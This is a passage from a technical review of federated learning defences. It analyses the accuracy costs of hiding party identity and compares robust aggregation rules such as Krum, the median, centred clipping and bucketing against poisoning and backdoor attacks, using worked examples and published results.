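To see why, split the errors at party $i$ into false positives, a share $FP_i$ of its records, and false negatives, a share $FN_i$. Each false positive adds one to the count of positive predictions and each false negative removes one, so

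$$|r_i - \pi_i| = |FP_i - FN_i| \;\leq\; FP_i + FN_i = e_i$$

Independence means that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the same number $r$. The distance between the base rates can't exceed the distance travelled by going through $r$, which gives

$$|\pi_1 - \pi_2| \;\leq\; |\pi_1 - r| + |r - \pi_2| \;\leq\; e_1 + e_2$$

For the earlier pair of hospitals, where 5% and 20% of patients have diabetes, the model's error rates must sum to at least 15 percentage points, so at least one must be 7.5% or more. If the model predicts diabetes for 5% of patients at both hospitals, it misses at least 15 of every 20 diabetics at the second.

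Training rarely achieves exact independence. When $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ, the same argument has one more step, from $r_1$ to $r_2$, and the bound becomes

$$e_1 + e_2 \;\geq\; |\pi_1 - \pi_2| - |r_1 - r_2|$$

A model that predicts diabetes for 8% of patients at one hospital and 17% at the other has prediction rates 9 points apart, so its errors at the two hospitals can sum to as little as 6 points. Each point of difference between the prediction rates lowers this minimum by one point.

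For labels with several classes, total variation distance replaces the base-rate gap. It is half the sum of the differences in class frequencies:

$$d(P_1, P_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k |P_1(k) - P_2(k)|$$

If three diagnoses make up 50%, 30% and 20% of one hospital's records and 20%, 30% and 50% of another's, the distance is 0.3 and the two hospitals' error rates must sum to at least 30 percentage points. The proof is the same, because a model's error rate is never smaller than the distance between the true and predicted class frequencies. Zhao and Gordon also give a bound for methods that hide the group in a network's internal features. This bound subtracts the distance between the two groups' feature distributions instead of the distance between their prediction distributions. The feature distance is at least as large, so this bound is never higher than the one based on predictions.

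With more than two groups, the bound generally has no closed formula, but the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022) shows that a linear program can compute it efficiently. In the yes-or-no case, though, each party's error is at least $|\pi_i - r|$, so the lower bound on average error is smallest when $r$ is the median of the base rates, weighted by the parties' sizes.

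### Which party bears the loss

Suppose the inputs determine every diagnosis, so an undefended model could make no errors. At one hospital 30% of patients have diabetes, and at the other 50%. If predictions are party-independent, the two hospitals' error rates must sum to at least 20 percentage points, and the defence causes all of these errors. If the hospitals are the same size, the average error rate is at least 10%. This minimum is the same for any common prediction rate between 30% and 50%, but the rate chosen changes how the errors are divided between the hospitals.

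Now let the 30% hospital hold nine tenths of the records. The model can predict diabetes for 30% of patients at both hospitals, be right about everybody at the large one, and miss 20 of every 100 patients at the small one. The average error is then only

$$0.9 \times 0\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2\%$$

Two fifths of the small hospital's diagnoses are wrong, even though overall accuracy is 98%. In general, the smallest possible average error is the base-rate gap multiplied by the smaller party's share of the records. Training minimises average loss, so it tends to put the errors on the smaller party. Zhao and Gordon make the same point about fairness, where overall error can stay low while the error for a minority group is large.

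The arithmetic is the same for ten hospitals of equal size, nine with a base rate of 30% and the tenth with a base rate of 50%. If the tenth hospital's local model were right more than 80% of the time, the hospital would do better with that model. It would then keep its local model under the release rule and get nothing in return for contributing its records.

### When the floor makes no difference

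The bound applies to the total error, which may already exceed it without any defence. As an extreme case, suppose the only information about diabetes in the inputs is which hospital the patient attends. The best undefended model predicts "no" at the hospital where 30% of patients have diabetes. At the hospital where 50% do, both answers are equally accurate, so the model can predict "no" there too. Its error rates are then 30% and 50%, and its predictions are already independent of the hospital, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy despite a base-rate gap of 20 points.

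Real data lie between this case and perfectly predictable labels. Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on the Adult census records. They trained one network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and a second to infer gender from the first network's last layer of features. Men made up 67.3% of the records, and 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a gap of 19.7 points. The paper reports the sum and the difference of the two groups' error rates. The separate rates below are calculated from these, with some rounding.

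| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Gap in prediction rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, the gap in predictions had fallen by 83% and overall error had risen by less than one point. This is consistent with the bound, because the undefended errors already summed to 27.5 points and even perfect independence requires a sum of only 19.7. Women, the smaller group, lost about 1.5 points of accuracy, and men about half a point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of overall error and hardly reduced the gap further. A weight that is too high can add much more error than the theory requires, and the bound can't be used to predict when this will happen.

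The small loss in Hayes and Ohrimenko's occupation experiment has the same two possible explanations, since the undefended model was already wrong for 28.5% of records and, after the defence, a fresh classifier still identified the party 19.3% of the time, which is better than chance. If the outputs for two of nine equal parties are a distance $d$ apart, the best classifier is right at least $(1+d)/9$ of the time. A rate of 19.3% therefore allows a distance of up to 0.74 between two of the parties, and subtracting 0.74 would remove the floor for almost any pair. A small average loss doesn't show that the parties were similar, or that the defence made their predictions similar.

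### Which differences between parties are expensive to hide

The bound depends only on how often each label occurs. The actual loss of accuracy also depends on other differences between the parties, and it can be far larger than the bound.

The worst case is a difference in label frequencies alone, where diabetics look the same at every hospital and so do healthy patients. Let $t$ be the share of diabetics that the model labels diabetic, and $f$ the share of healthy patients it wrongly labels diabetic. The model can't tell the hospitals' patients apart, so $t$ and $f$ are the same everywhere, and hospital $i$'s prediction rate is $\pi_i t + (1-\pi_i) f$. The gap between two hospitals' rates is then

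$$|r_1 - r_2| = |\pi_1 - \pi_2| \cdot |t - f|$$

This is zero only if $t = f$, meaning the model predicts diabetes for healthy patients as often as for diabetics. Perfect independence therefore makes the predictions useless, and with base rates of 30% and 50%, the best the model can do is predict "no" for everyone, for an average error of 40% at equal-sized hospitals. A model can reach the bound of 10% only if the inputs reveal which hospital a patient attends, so that it can treat similar patients differently.

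The formula also applies when the model only partly hides which hospital a record came from. A good model with $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 5% has a prediction gap of 18 points, and halving the gap requires halving the difference between $t$ and $f$. But an 18-point gap is only weak evidence of a record's hospital, so a mild penalty may barely change the model, giving little protection and a small measured loss of accuracy.

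Hiding which hospital a patient came from may not reduce accuracy. If the hospitals' data differ only in ways unrelated to diabetes, such as the make of the laboratory equipment, a model can ignore the difference and remain perfectly accurate. If the difference affects the risk of diabetes, as body weight does, the base rates of diabetes usually differ too, and the floor applies.

The defence can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and 30% of the patients at each have diabetes. At the first, the available measurements determine the diagnosis exactly, while at the second they only show that each patient has a 30% risk. An undefended model makes no errors at the first hospital and predicts "no" for everybody at the second, for an average error of 15%. To make the prediction rates equal with the fewest added errors, the model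 must predict diabetes for a random 30% of the second hospital's patients. This raises the error there from 30% to 42%, and the average from 15% to 21%.

The third possibility is that the hospitals assign different correct labels to the same measurements. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, but the stricter one diagnoses diabetes in 30% of them and the other in 50%. The 20% between the two thresholds count as healthy at one hospital and diabetic at the other, so the error rates of any single model without the hospital as an input sum to at least 20 percentage points across the two hospitals. The model's outputs are already independent of the hospital because its inputs are, so the defence adds no further error. A better remedy is to give the hospitals different models.

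So the base-rate gap alone doesn't reliably predict the loss of accuracy. The same 20-point gap can mean an average loss of 40 points, 10 points or none, depending on whether the inputs identify the party and whether a single model could have been right in the first place. Parties can estimate the gap from label counts before training, but they need to test the actual defence to know how much it will reduce accuracy.

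### The frontier between accuracy and independence

A defence can usually hide some of the information about the party, rather than all or none of it. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied which combinations of accuracy and independence from the party are possible. They describe any summary $Z$ of the input, such as a network's internal features or its output, by two numbers. The first is the mutual information $I(Y;Z)$, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. The second is $I(Q;Z)$, the same quantity for the party $Q$. Ideally, $I(Y;Z)$ is high and $I(Q;Z)$ is zero.

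Two points bound the region of interest when the inputs fully determine both a yes-or-no label and which of two parties a record came from. With $\Delta$ for the base-rate gap, they are

$$\max_{I(Q;Z)=0} I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(Q) \qquad\qquad \min_{I(Y;Z)=H(Y)} I(Q;Z) = I(Q;Y)$$

The left formula gives the most information a summary can contain about the label if it contains none about the party. The right formula gives the least information a summary can contain about the party if it keeps all the information about the label. If labels and parties are independent, both penalties are zero, and some summary keeps all the information about the label and none about the party.

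The hospitals where 30% and 50% of patients are diabetic show where the first formula comes from. We can sort each hospital's patients into three groups and use each patient's group as the summary. The first group holds 30% of each hospital's patients, all diabetic, and the second holds 50%, all healthy. The remaining 20% are healthy at the first hospital and diabetic at the second. Each group is the same size at both hospitals, so knowing a patient's group doesn't help identify the hospital. The group determines the diagnosis for 80% of patients. For the rest, the diagnosis depends entirely on the hospital, so the remaining uncertainty is $0.2 \times H(Q)$, which is the loss in the formula.

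For hospitals of equal size, $H(Y)$ is 0.97 bits. A perfectly accurate model reveals only 0.03 bits about the hospital, but removing those 0.03 bits also removes 0.2 bits of information about the diagnosis. The server can reach intermediate points by randomly choosing which of the two summaries to use for each patient. Using each summary for half the patients gives the average of the two points. The proof that the possible region is convex uses this mixing.

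The formula depends on the parties' relative sizes through $H(Q)$, which is largest when the parties are equal in size and approaches zero when one is tiny. Zhao, Dan and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve independence by making its errors on the smaller group. Because the formula measures average loss, it can hide a large loss for a small party, just as average accuracy can.

They add in a footnote that $\Delta \cdot H(Q)$ is an additional loss even when the inputs don't fully determine the labels. This doesn't always hold. In the earlier case where the inputs revealed only the hospital, hiding the hospital loses only 0.03 bits about the diagnosis, because that is all the information the inputs contained about it.

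For a continuous outcome such as blood-sugar level, they derive a limit for every degree of hiding. Accuracy is now the share of the outcome's variance that the summary explains. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between outcome and party, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the variance in party identity that the summary still explains. With $\sin^2\theta = \rho^2$ and $\sin^2\varphi = \alpha$, their bound simplifies to

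$$\text{share of variance explained} \;\leq\; \cos^2(\theta - \varphi) \qquad \text{for } \alpha \leq \rho^2$$

If the party accounts for 5% of the variance in blood sugar, hiding the party completely leaves at least an additional 5% of the variance unexplained. Removing half of the party information leaves at least an additional 0.4% unexplained, and removing nine tenths leaves at least an additional 2.4%. Removing the last tenth therefore adds about as much to the minimum loss as removing the first nine tenths. This is another reason why a defence that hides the party incompletely can show a very small loss.

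The limit is exact when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. A party's identity takes only a few values, so it isn't Gaussian. For parties, the curve therefore shows the smallest possible loss of accuracy, and the actual loss may be larger.

The researchers also measured how close trained models come to the frontier, again with income and gender on Adult. An ordinary network's features held 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender. Adversarial training cut the information about income by 6%, to 0.202 bits, and the information about gender by 26%, to 0.068 bits. According to the formulas, a summary could hold up to 0.628 bits about income and none about gender. Part of the gap between 0.202 and 0.628 must come from incomes that the census attributes cannot predict, since the formulas assume perfect predictability. But the adversarial network's features also held more information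 about gender than predicting income requires, because even perfect knowledge of income would reveal only 0.037 bits about gender.

### Requiring independence only among records with the same label

One way to avoid the base-rate bound is to require independence only among records with the same label, a variant that Louppe and colleagues described. The rate of positive predictions among diabetics must then be the same at every hospital, and so must the rate among healthy patients. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) applies this requirement to fairness between groups. Its method trains two adversaries, networks that try to guess the group, one on the positive records and one on the negative.

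A perfect classifier meets this requirement whatever the base rates are, so the requirement no longer forces a minimum loss of accuracy. The paper proves that the gap in prediction rates can now be as large as the base-rate gap, but no larger. It also proves that the two groups' error rates sum to at most twice the sum of the false positive and false negative rates.

Compared with full independence, this requirement preserves the most accuracy where full independence reduced it most. If hospitals differ only in label frequencies, $t$ and $f$ are already the same at each hospital, so the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy at all.

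It can be ruinous elsewhere, however. Return to the two hospitals with identical patients and different thresholds. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of positive predictions among patients above both thresholds, between them, and below both. These groups make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the patients. At the stricter hospital only the first group is diabetic, and at the other the first two are, so equal treatment of diabetics and of healthy patients requires

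$$a = \frac{30a + 20b}{50} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20b + 50c}{70} = c$$

The first equation gives $a = b$ and the second gives $b = c$. The model must make positive predictions equally often in all three groups, so its predictions are useless.

| Only difference between the hospitals | Full independence | Independence among records with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| How common diabetes is | useless predictions | no cost |
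| Which measurements count as diabetes | no cost beyond the single model's own errors | useless predictions |
| Which patients attend | costly if the difference affects predicted risk | costly if cases are harder to recognise at one hospital |

The entries for useless predictions assume exact independence and a model that doesn't know the hospital. A real defence would fall well short of exact independence, but the table shows the direction of its effect. Parties therefore need to know how they differ before they choose between the two requirements.

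Zhao, Coston and colleagues used two datasets to compare several methods of hiding the group. On COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years (40.0% of white defendants and 52.9% of black defendants did), every method increased error, and theirs increased it least. On Adult, their method nearly eliminated a difference of about 12 percentage points between men's and women's error rates. But it lowered accuracy, mainly because they had also changed the training to give both labels equal weight, although fewer than a quarter of the records were positive. A group of hospitals predicting a rare disease would have the same problem if it copied the whole method, but it could use the two adversaries without the reweighting.

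The researchers' data contained no poisoned records, so the effect on security is inferred. A model that reproduces every reported label satisfies the requirement, even if some of the labels are false. An attacker can also report its chosen label more often, and the model may then predict that label more often without penalty. Full independence would counteract that increase.

But the weaker requirement can detect an attack that full independence misses. Suppose 10% of patients at every hospital carry a gene variant, and 45% of carriers and 20% of other patients have diabetes. The attacker who changes only labels controls one hospital and labels all of its carriers diabetic. The hospitals' inputs are identical overall, so a penalty on the outputs has no effect. But among patients labelled diabetic, carriers make up 36% at the attacker's hospital and 20% elsewhere. If the model gives carriers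 higher scores, an adversary that sees only those patients can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, and training would then weaken the model's link between the variant and diabetes. It would also weaken a true link at an honest hospital whose carriers really were at higher risk.

A related privacy result, in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026), concerns an attacker who queries a model to learn which of two populations it was trained on. The theorem bounds the attacker's advantage by the largest difference in the model's prediction rates between groups with the same label, multiplied by a measure of how much the populations' make-up differs. By this bound, the attacker gains no advantage if the model treats the groups identically within each label. However, the derivation uses the same label frequencies for both populations. If the frequencies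 are 30% and 50%, a perfect classifier has no difference within either label, but anyone who compares its predictions on the two populations can see the 20-point gap. Identical treatment within each label therefore leaves the label frequency visible, and this is what a poisoner can alter most easily.

### Evidence from tests on new domains

The largest body of experiments on this kind of training comes from domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and test it on a source it has never seen. The domains might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. A well-known method, DANN, works like party-independent training, except that it removes information about the domain from the main network's features instead of from the final scores.

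The results have been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the final model. It compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training on the combined data matched the best results on all of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this finding with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

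The figures for individual datasets are less one-sided. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints DomainBed results for PACS, a dataset of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, on which ordinary training averaged 85.5% and DANN 83.7%. DANN was better on art (86.4% against 84.7%) but much worse on sketches (73.5% against 79.3%). For photographs from four wildlife-camera locations, *DGSAM* (2025) lists 46.1% for ordinary training, 46.7% for DANN and 45.8% for CDANN, a variant that takes the label into account. These differences mean little, because many of the individual wildlife results vary by one to four points between runs.

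CDANN's results don't show that conditioning on the label helps in general. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) compared methods over six image styles, and DANN and CDANN both averaged 38.3% accuracy. CORAL, which only aligns simple statistics of the features across domains, reached 41.5%. CORAL also did slightly better than ordinary training on PACS and on the wildlife photographs, with 86.2% and 47.7%. So reducing differences between domains doesn't always lower accuracy, and some of DANN's poor results may come from the difficulty of training two networks against each other.

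These benchmarks favor domain-adversarial training more than joint training among hospitals would, because they never measure accuracy on the domains that supplied the training data. They are most relevant to a group that plans to give its model to hospitals outside the group, and even there DANN hasn't reliably beaten ordinary training. The benchmarks also contain no poisoned data, so they measure only how hiding the domain affects accuracy.

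## Combining updates so that unusual parties count for less

Most defences in federated learning change how the server combines the parties' updates. A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation that limits how far a few extreme updates can shift the result. Honest parties with unusual data send extreme updates too, and the rules differ in how much of those updates they keep.

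### How the rules work

Suppose five hospitals train a model with one parameter, and their updates are 2, 4, 5, 8 and 40. The right answer is the average of all five, 11.8, if every hospital is honest, and the average of the first four, 4.75, if the fifth is an attacker. The server's operator doesn't know which is true and prepares for one attacker ($f = 1$) among five parties ($n = 5$).

Krum, which dates from 2017, uses a single party's update. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours (two in this example), then picks the update with the smallest total. Here that update is 4, with a total of $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and the other four hospitals contribute nothing in that round. A variant called Multi-Krum averages the $n - f$ updates with the lowest totals, which gives 4.75.

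The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, here 5. In a model with millions of parameters, different hospitals supply the middle value for different parameters, so the combined update may not resemble any single hospital's update.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. It drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and averages the rest, which gives $(4 + 5 + 8)/3 = 5.67$. This discards the 2 as well as the 40, although the 2 is not unusual.

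The geometric median is the point whose total distance to all the updates is smallest. With one parameter, this is the ordinary median, 5, and an update of 4,000 would affect it no more than an update of 40. With more parameters, the geometric median treats each update as a whole. The server has to approximate it by averaging repeatedly, each time giving less weight to updates far from the current estimate.

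Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result, and limits how far each update $x_i$ can pull the result away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

With $v = 3$ and a clipping radius $\tau$ of 10, the five differences are −1, 1, 2, 5 and 37. The rule cuts the 37 to 10, so the result is $3 + 17/5 = 6.4$. With a radius above 37, it would clip nothing and return the plain average.

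All of these results lie between 4 and 6.4. They are good answers if the fifth hospital is an attacker and poor ones if it is honest.

In small groups, some of the rules coincide or lose their guarantees. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) notes that with four parties, the median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are the same calculation, because both average the two middle values. Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers needs at least $2f + 3$ parties, so it doesn't cover even one attacker in a group of four.

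### Honest parties on two sides

The rules can go wrong even when no party is extreme or attacking. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of honest parties hold alternating values of +1 and −1, so the mean is close to 0. With 11 parties, six at +1 and five at −1, the mean is 0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, so almost half of the parties have no effect on the result. Krum returns +1 because a party at +1 has five others at distance zero, while a party at −1 has only four.

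The trimmed mean depends on $f$, the assumed number of attackers. With $f = 1$ it returns 0.11, but with $f = 5$ only the middle value is left and it returns +1. Centred clipping that starts from 0 shortens the updates on both sides equally, so its result stays between 0 and 0.09.

When the gap between the two sides comes from differences in the parties' data, the same side has the majority every round. If the gap came from chance, the majority would change from round to round, and larger batches of records would shrink the gap. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that with more than two groups of honest parties, the geometric median can also produce a compromise that matches no party's direction.

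Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 20 parties (24 according to an appendix) and no attackers. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and gave each party an equal slice, so about half the parties had only the most common digit. The first two columns of results below show the test accuracy in this experiment, and the other two come from a second experiment with attackers.

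| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, differing data | 5 of 25 copy a party, similar data | 5 of 25 copy a party, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

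When the parties held similar data, every rule lowered accuracy by about one point or less. When their data differed, Krum lowered it by 9 points, the geometric median by 16 and the median by 18. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, models trained with these rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

Even these figures overstate how well the rules work, because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test, and a model that recognised only the three most common could score about 88%. On a test with equal numbers of each digit, the same model would score around 30%.

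Centred clipping lost no accuracy in this test, partly because of its radius, which Karimireddy and colleagues fixed at 10. If few honest updates were longer than that, the rule did almost the same thing as averaging. In that case it would easily preserve accuracy, and its protection has to be checked under attack.

### Attackers who copy an honest party

In the second experiment, 5 of 25 parties were attackers, and the digits were equally common. The attackers watched the honest updates for about one pass through the data, found the direction in which these varied most, and picked an honest party far out in that direction. From then on, they sent exact copies of that party's updates without poisoning anything, and no filter can separate the copies from the originals.

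When the parties' data differed, plain averaging beat every robust rule. Averaging counts the copied party six times instead of once, which distorts the result a little, but median-type rules can flip to the opposite value. Suppose two attackers join the 11 parties above and copy a party at −1. The mean only moves from 0.09 to −0.08, while the median jumps from +1 to −1. Krum did worst, at 37.33%. The six identical updates are at distance zero from one another, which lowers their distance totals and makes Krum more likely to pick one of them.

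Most of the damage here came from the defence, which means an attacker can use a robust rule against honest minorities without sending anything false. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single party can move the average anywhere by sending a large enough update.

MNIST is also an easy dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that results on it can overstate how well a method will work on harder images. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the rules fail than of how well they would work on other datasets.

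### Averaging in small random groups first

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles each round's updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages.

Suppose six of ten hospitals send +1 and four send −1, so the mean is 0.2 and the median is +1. If the server pairs the hospitals at random and averages each pair, a mixed pair gives 0. The median of the five averages is then 0 in 20 of every 21 possible pairings and +1 in the other. The result is usually much closer to the mean, and no hospital is outvoted every time.

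Averaging honest updates in groups of $s$ before applying the aggregation rule divides the expected squared distance between any two of the rule's inputs by $s$. The average of a group without attackers equals the honest parties' average in expectation, so every honest party influences the model over many rounds.

The drawback is that an attacker taints its whole group. If one of ten hospitals is an attacker, 10% of the updates are malicious. With groups of two, one group in five is tainted, or 20%. With groups of five, one of the two groups is tainted, and no rule can identify the honest one. In the worst case, every attacker lands in a different group, and groups of size $s$ make the tainted share $s$ times as large.

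With $s = 2$ and no attackers, bucketing raised accuracy on differing data to 93.27% for Krum, 95.59% for the median and 97.34% for the geometric median. Under the copying attack, the figures rose to 53.15%, 78.60% and 91.17% respectively, so the geometric median recovered most of its loss but Krum remained far too inaccurate to use. Centred clipping reached 92.56%, still just behind averaging at 92.67%.

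Groups of hospitals are often too small for bucketing. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) states that the number of buckets must exceed $2f$, where $f$ is the number of attackers. With two hospitals per bucket, four hospitals can't guard against even one attacker, six can guard against one, and ten can guard against at most two.

### Changing only what most parties agree on

The invariant aggregator, which Wang and colleagues designed against backdoors, works on one parameter at a time and looks first at the signs of the updates. For parameter $k$, let $g_{i,k}$ be party $i$'s update. The server calculates the sign consistency

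$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sign}(g_{i,k})\right|$$

which is 1 if all $N$ parties want to move the parameter the same way and 0 if they split evenly. If the consistency is below a threshold, the server leaves the parameter alone. Otherwise it applies a trimmed mean, which in the experiments dropped a quarter of the values at each end.

The trimming is necessary because agreement on the sign of an update doesn't limit the size of any one party's update. If nine hospitals send +1 and an attacker sends −20, the sign consistency is 0.8, but the average is −1.1, while the trimmed mean is +1.

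The sign test protects against some attacks that trimming misses. If 4 of 20 parties are malicious and the server only trims, the attackers can influence the direction in which a parameter moves once two honest updates happen to point their way. If the server also applies a sign test with a threshold of 0.2, they need nine of the 16 honest updates. Wang and colleagues model disagreement among honest updates as noise. If honest parties disagree because their data differ, the test also removes the parameter changes they disagree about.

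A threshold of 0.2 requires about 60% of parties to agree, and one of 0.6 requires about 80%. The stricter threshold entirely blocks a change that seven of ten hospitals favor and three oppose, so the rule can block a majority as well as a minority.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), tweet sentiment, and phishing emails. Of the 100 parties, 15 or 20 took part in each round. The attackers, 20% of the parties (10% for tweets), planted backdoors using inputs that honest parties rarely have. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean inputs, then attack success rate.

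| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 71.8%, 0.0% | 73.1%, 9.5% | 99.9%, 0.0% |
| Invariant aggregator, no attack | 68.5%, 0.0% | 69.1%, 9.5% | 99.9%, 0.0% |
| Averaging, attacked | 67.9%, 71.7% | 72.2%, 44.0% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Invariant aggregator, attacked | 67.7%, 0.1% | 68.7%, 29.6% | 99.9%, 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 68.7%, 51.2% | 72.8%, 64.0% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
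| Geometric median, attacked | 68.5%, 85.3% | 71.8%, 70.4% | 99.9%, 99.9% |
| Krum, attacked | 14.0%, 27.5% | 57.9%, 76.6% | 99.9%, 99.9% |

The older rules protected poorly against these backdoors. On the Twitter data, the attack was more successful with all three than with plain averaging. A backdoor can work by altering only a small fraction of the parameters, so a malicious update can look more typical than an honest one.

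The invariant aggregator stopped the attack almost completely on two of the datasets, but it lowers accuracy more than the paper's headline figure suggests. The published loss of 1.2% compares the aggregator with averaging when both are under attack, and the attack had already lowered averaging's accuracy. Without an attack, the aggregator loses 3.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.0 on Twitter and no accuracy on phishing, with one of these results reported in an appendix. The average loss is 2.4 points, twice the headline figure.

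Twitter also got the least protection, even though it had half the share of attackers. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that different users' tweets share few features that a model can rely on. Shapes help identify an object in anyone's photographs, but the sentiment of a tweet depends on the whole sentence. Nguyen and colleagues similarly describe tweets grouped by user as short, noisy and very uneven from one user to the next.

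Separate tests of the two components support part of this. On the Twitter data under attack, the trimmed mean alone scored 72.8%, slightly above averaging, and the sign test alone scored 65.2%. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the sign test, as one would expect if users disagree about many parameters.

But the thresholds also differed, at 0.6 for Twitter and 0.2 for CIFAR-10, so on Twitter 13 of the 15 parties in a round had to agree. Wang and colleagues raised the threshold where they needed more robustness, so harder attacks and larger accuracy losses went together by design. The phishing model also used 0.6 and lost no accuracy, but that task was so easy that averaging was right 99.9% of the time. Running Twitter at 0.2 would show how much of the loss comes from the data.

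On CIFAR-10, the parties' label mixes become more uneven as the parameter $\alpha$ falls. The rule's accuracy was 69.6% at $\alpha = 1$, 67.7% at 0.5 and 63.2% at 0.2, while the attack success rate stayed at about 0.1% or below. Without matching figures for plain averaging, we cannot tell how much of the 6.4-point drop comes from the defence and how much from the differences in data, which lower accuracy on their own.

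### Rules from 2025 and 2026

Newer work tends to use harder tests, with more attackers and larger differences between parties, and Krum's results have not improved. In the *SpectralKrum* experiments on differing data, Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy across attacks, lower than the coordinate-wise median.

Centred clipping is the best of the older rules when nobody attacks, but it has a serious weakness. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clipped outlier still contributes as much as the clipping radius allows in every round. In the five-hospital example, repeating the clipping step until the result stops changing gives 7.25, while the honest hospitals average 4.75. The bias grows with the share of attackers and with how much the parties' data differ.

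Their own rule, truncated-quadratic aggregation, gives full weight to updates within the radius and none to those outside it. In the example, the result is exactly 4.75. They compared the rule with older ones under six attacks, including copying, reversed updates and false labels. To make the parties' data differ, they sorted a share of the data by label before handing it out and distributed the rest at random. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy over the six attacks.

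| Rule | MNIST, 50% sorted, 6 of 20 malicious | MNIST, 70% sorted, 6 of 20 malicious | CIFAR-10, 40% sorted, 4 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4% | 92.1% | 68.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 10.3% | 46.8% |
| Krum (revised version) | 50.3% | 10.2% | 39.9% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.4% | 53.3% |
| Centred clipping (as Huber loss) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 42.2% |

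Guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. With the same number of attackers, the median was usable with 50% sorted data but useless with 70%. Some of these attacks were also stronger than earlier ones. In one, the attackers send the honest average with its sign reversed. Karimireddy and colleagues had scaled this reversed average down to a tenth, but here the attackers enlarged it until it was larger than the honest updates.

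The truncated-quadratic rule also ignores honest outliers, so an honest value of 40 would have no effect. The copying attack gives some idea of how much accuracy this loses, because the copies are no more extreme than honest updates and the only problem is that one party is over-represented. With 70% of the MNIST data sorted, the truncated-quadratic rule scored 92.6% under that attack and centred clipping scored 95.7%, although the truncated-quadratic rule is the safest against large malicious updates.

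Other researchers try to make honest updates more alike before applying the rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. For the five hospitals, the first four updates all become 4.75 and the fifth becomes 14.25, so the median is 4.75. All four similar hospitals now influence the result, which is an improvement on Krum, but the fifth still has almost no influence.

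Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, address the cause of the differences between parties' updates. If parties differ only in label frequencies, each can weight its records to match an agreed mix of labels. A record with label $y$ gets the weight $q^y / p_i^y$, where $q^y$ is the label's share in the agreed mix and $p_i^y$ is its share at party $i$. Suppose 5% of patients have diabetes at one hospital and 20% at another, and the agreed share is 12.5%. A diabetic's record then counts 2.5 times at the first hospital and 0.625 times at the second. With enough records, the two hospitals' updates become nearly identical, so neither looks suspicious.

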